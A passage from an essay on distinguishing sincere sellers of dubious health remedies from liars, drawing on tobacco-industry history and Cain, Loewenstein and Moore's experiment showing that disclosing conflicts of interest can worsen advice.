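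Sellers outside the laboratory usually know what they earn. The woman with a warehouse full of capsules will always know that she wants them to work, but she could have a statistician analyse her trial without knowing which group took them. A shop could let staff choose which remedies to stock before telling them the profit on each.

### Predictions that can fail

A seller who can't avoid knowing her interests can still say in advance what she expects to happen. Maggiore counted her children's good health as evidence for her view but did not count her daughter's death as evidence against it. If someone had asked her that March which illness in either child would change her mind, she would at least have had to answer before there was a death to explain.

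In 1972, a vice president of Philip Morris said, "If our product is harmful, we'll stop making it." The promise sounded testable, but he did not say what would count as harm or who would decide, so the company never had to keep it.

A record of specific predictions can also show how far to trust a speaker, whether or not she believes her own claims. Suppose a seller says she is 90 per cent sure of each of ten predictions about how her customers will do, and only five come true. If she were as reliable as she claims, and the predictions were independent, the chance of five or fewer coming true would be about 1 in 600. This test takes a long time when the harm is slow to appear. With a delay of about 25 years between smoking and death, a prediction made in 1954 could not have been checked until about 1979.

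### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Many professions rely on advisers disclosing their interests so that clients can allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a better look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the people whose advisers gained from a high estimate learned of that incentive.

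People who knew about their advisers' conflict of interest trusted the advice less, but not enough to make up for their advisers' greater exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of people who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. For illustration, suppose a jar of money holds $15. If the listener doesn't know about the adviser's interest, the adviser says $20 and the listener guesses $17. If the listener knows, the adviser says $24, and the listener subtracts $6 instead of $3 and guesses $18.

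Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, and she may feel less obliged to be honest with someone who has been warned. The second reason could apply to sincere advocates as well as liars, since a seller who has printed "I profit from these sales" on her website may stop asking herself whether the profit affects her judgement.

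The experiment gave listeners one warning and no way to look for another adviser, so it does not show that disclosure always backfires. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported experiments in which advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, and more did so when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better by leading advisers to give up commissions than by helping clients correct for them. Disclosure did little against the tobacco industry, even though the companies signed the 1954 advertisement and every reader could see who was paying for it.

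### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Critics who call a sincere seller a liar make an accusation she can disprove, and they may also strengthen her beliefs. Jarry, of the McGill Office for Science and Society, points out that many sellers of alternative remedies think every doctor is secretly working for the drug companies. Critics who call all such sellers swindlers are making much the same accusation in reverse. A customer who hears both accusations, and knows that her own seller is kind and takes the capsules herself, has a reason to believe the seller.

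Smith suggests that health workers try motivational interviewing, in which they ask people about their own reasons and worries instead of arguing with them, though she says there is not yet good evidence on how to counter HIV denial. Anyone who starts by accusing a believer of fraud is unlikely to have that conversation.

Treating a liar as sincere can do far more harm. The tobacco companies presented themselves as honest doubters who wanted more research, and for years many people treated them that way. Fair-minded people respond to a sincere sceptic by offering to re-examine the question, and each re-examination gave the companies more time to sell cigarettes. Reasoned argument could not have changed their position, because their own scientists had already accepted the evidence.

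Wrongly accusing a company of lying and wrongly trusting one call for different precautions from different people. Suppose each company has a 20 per cent chance of hiding an unfavourable trial. A critic who publicly accuses 100 such companies of lying will be wrong about 80 of them, and many of those will be able to show it. A regulator can ask all 100 for their raw data without accusing any of them. If each request costs $1 million and each hidden trial would do $50 million of harm, the regulator spends $100 million to prevent up to $1 billion of harm. Requesting the data also helps when a company is sincere, because data that a believer has explained away will look much the same to an outsider as data that a liar has hidden.
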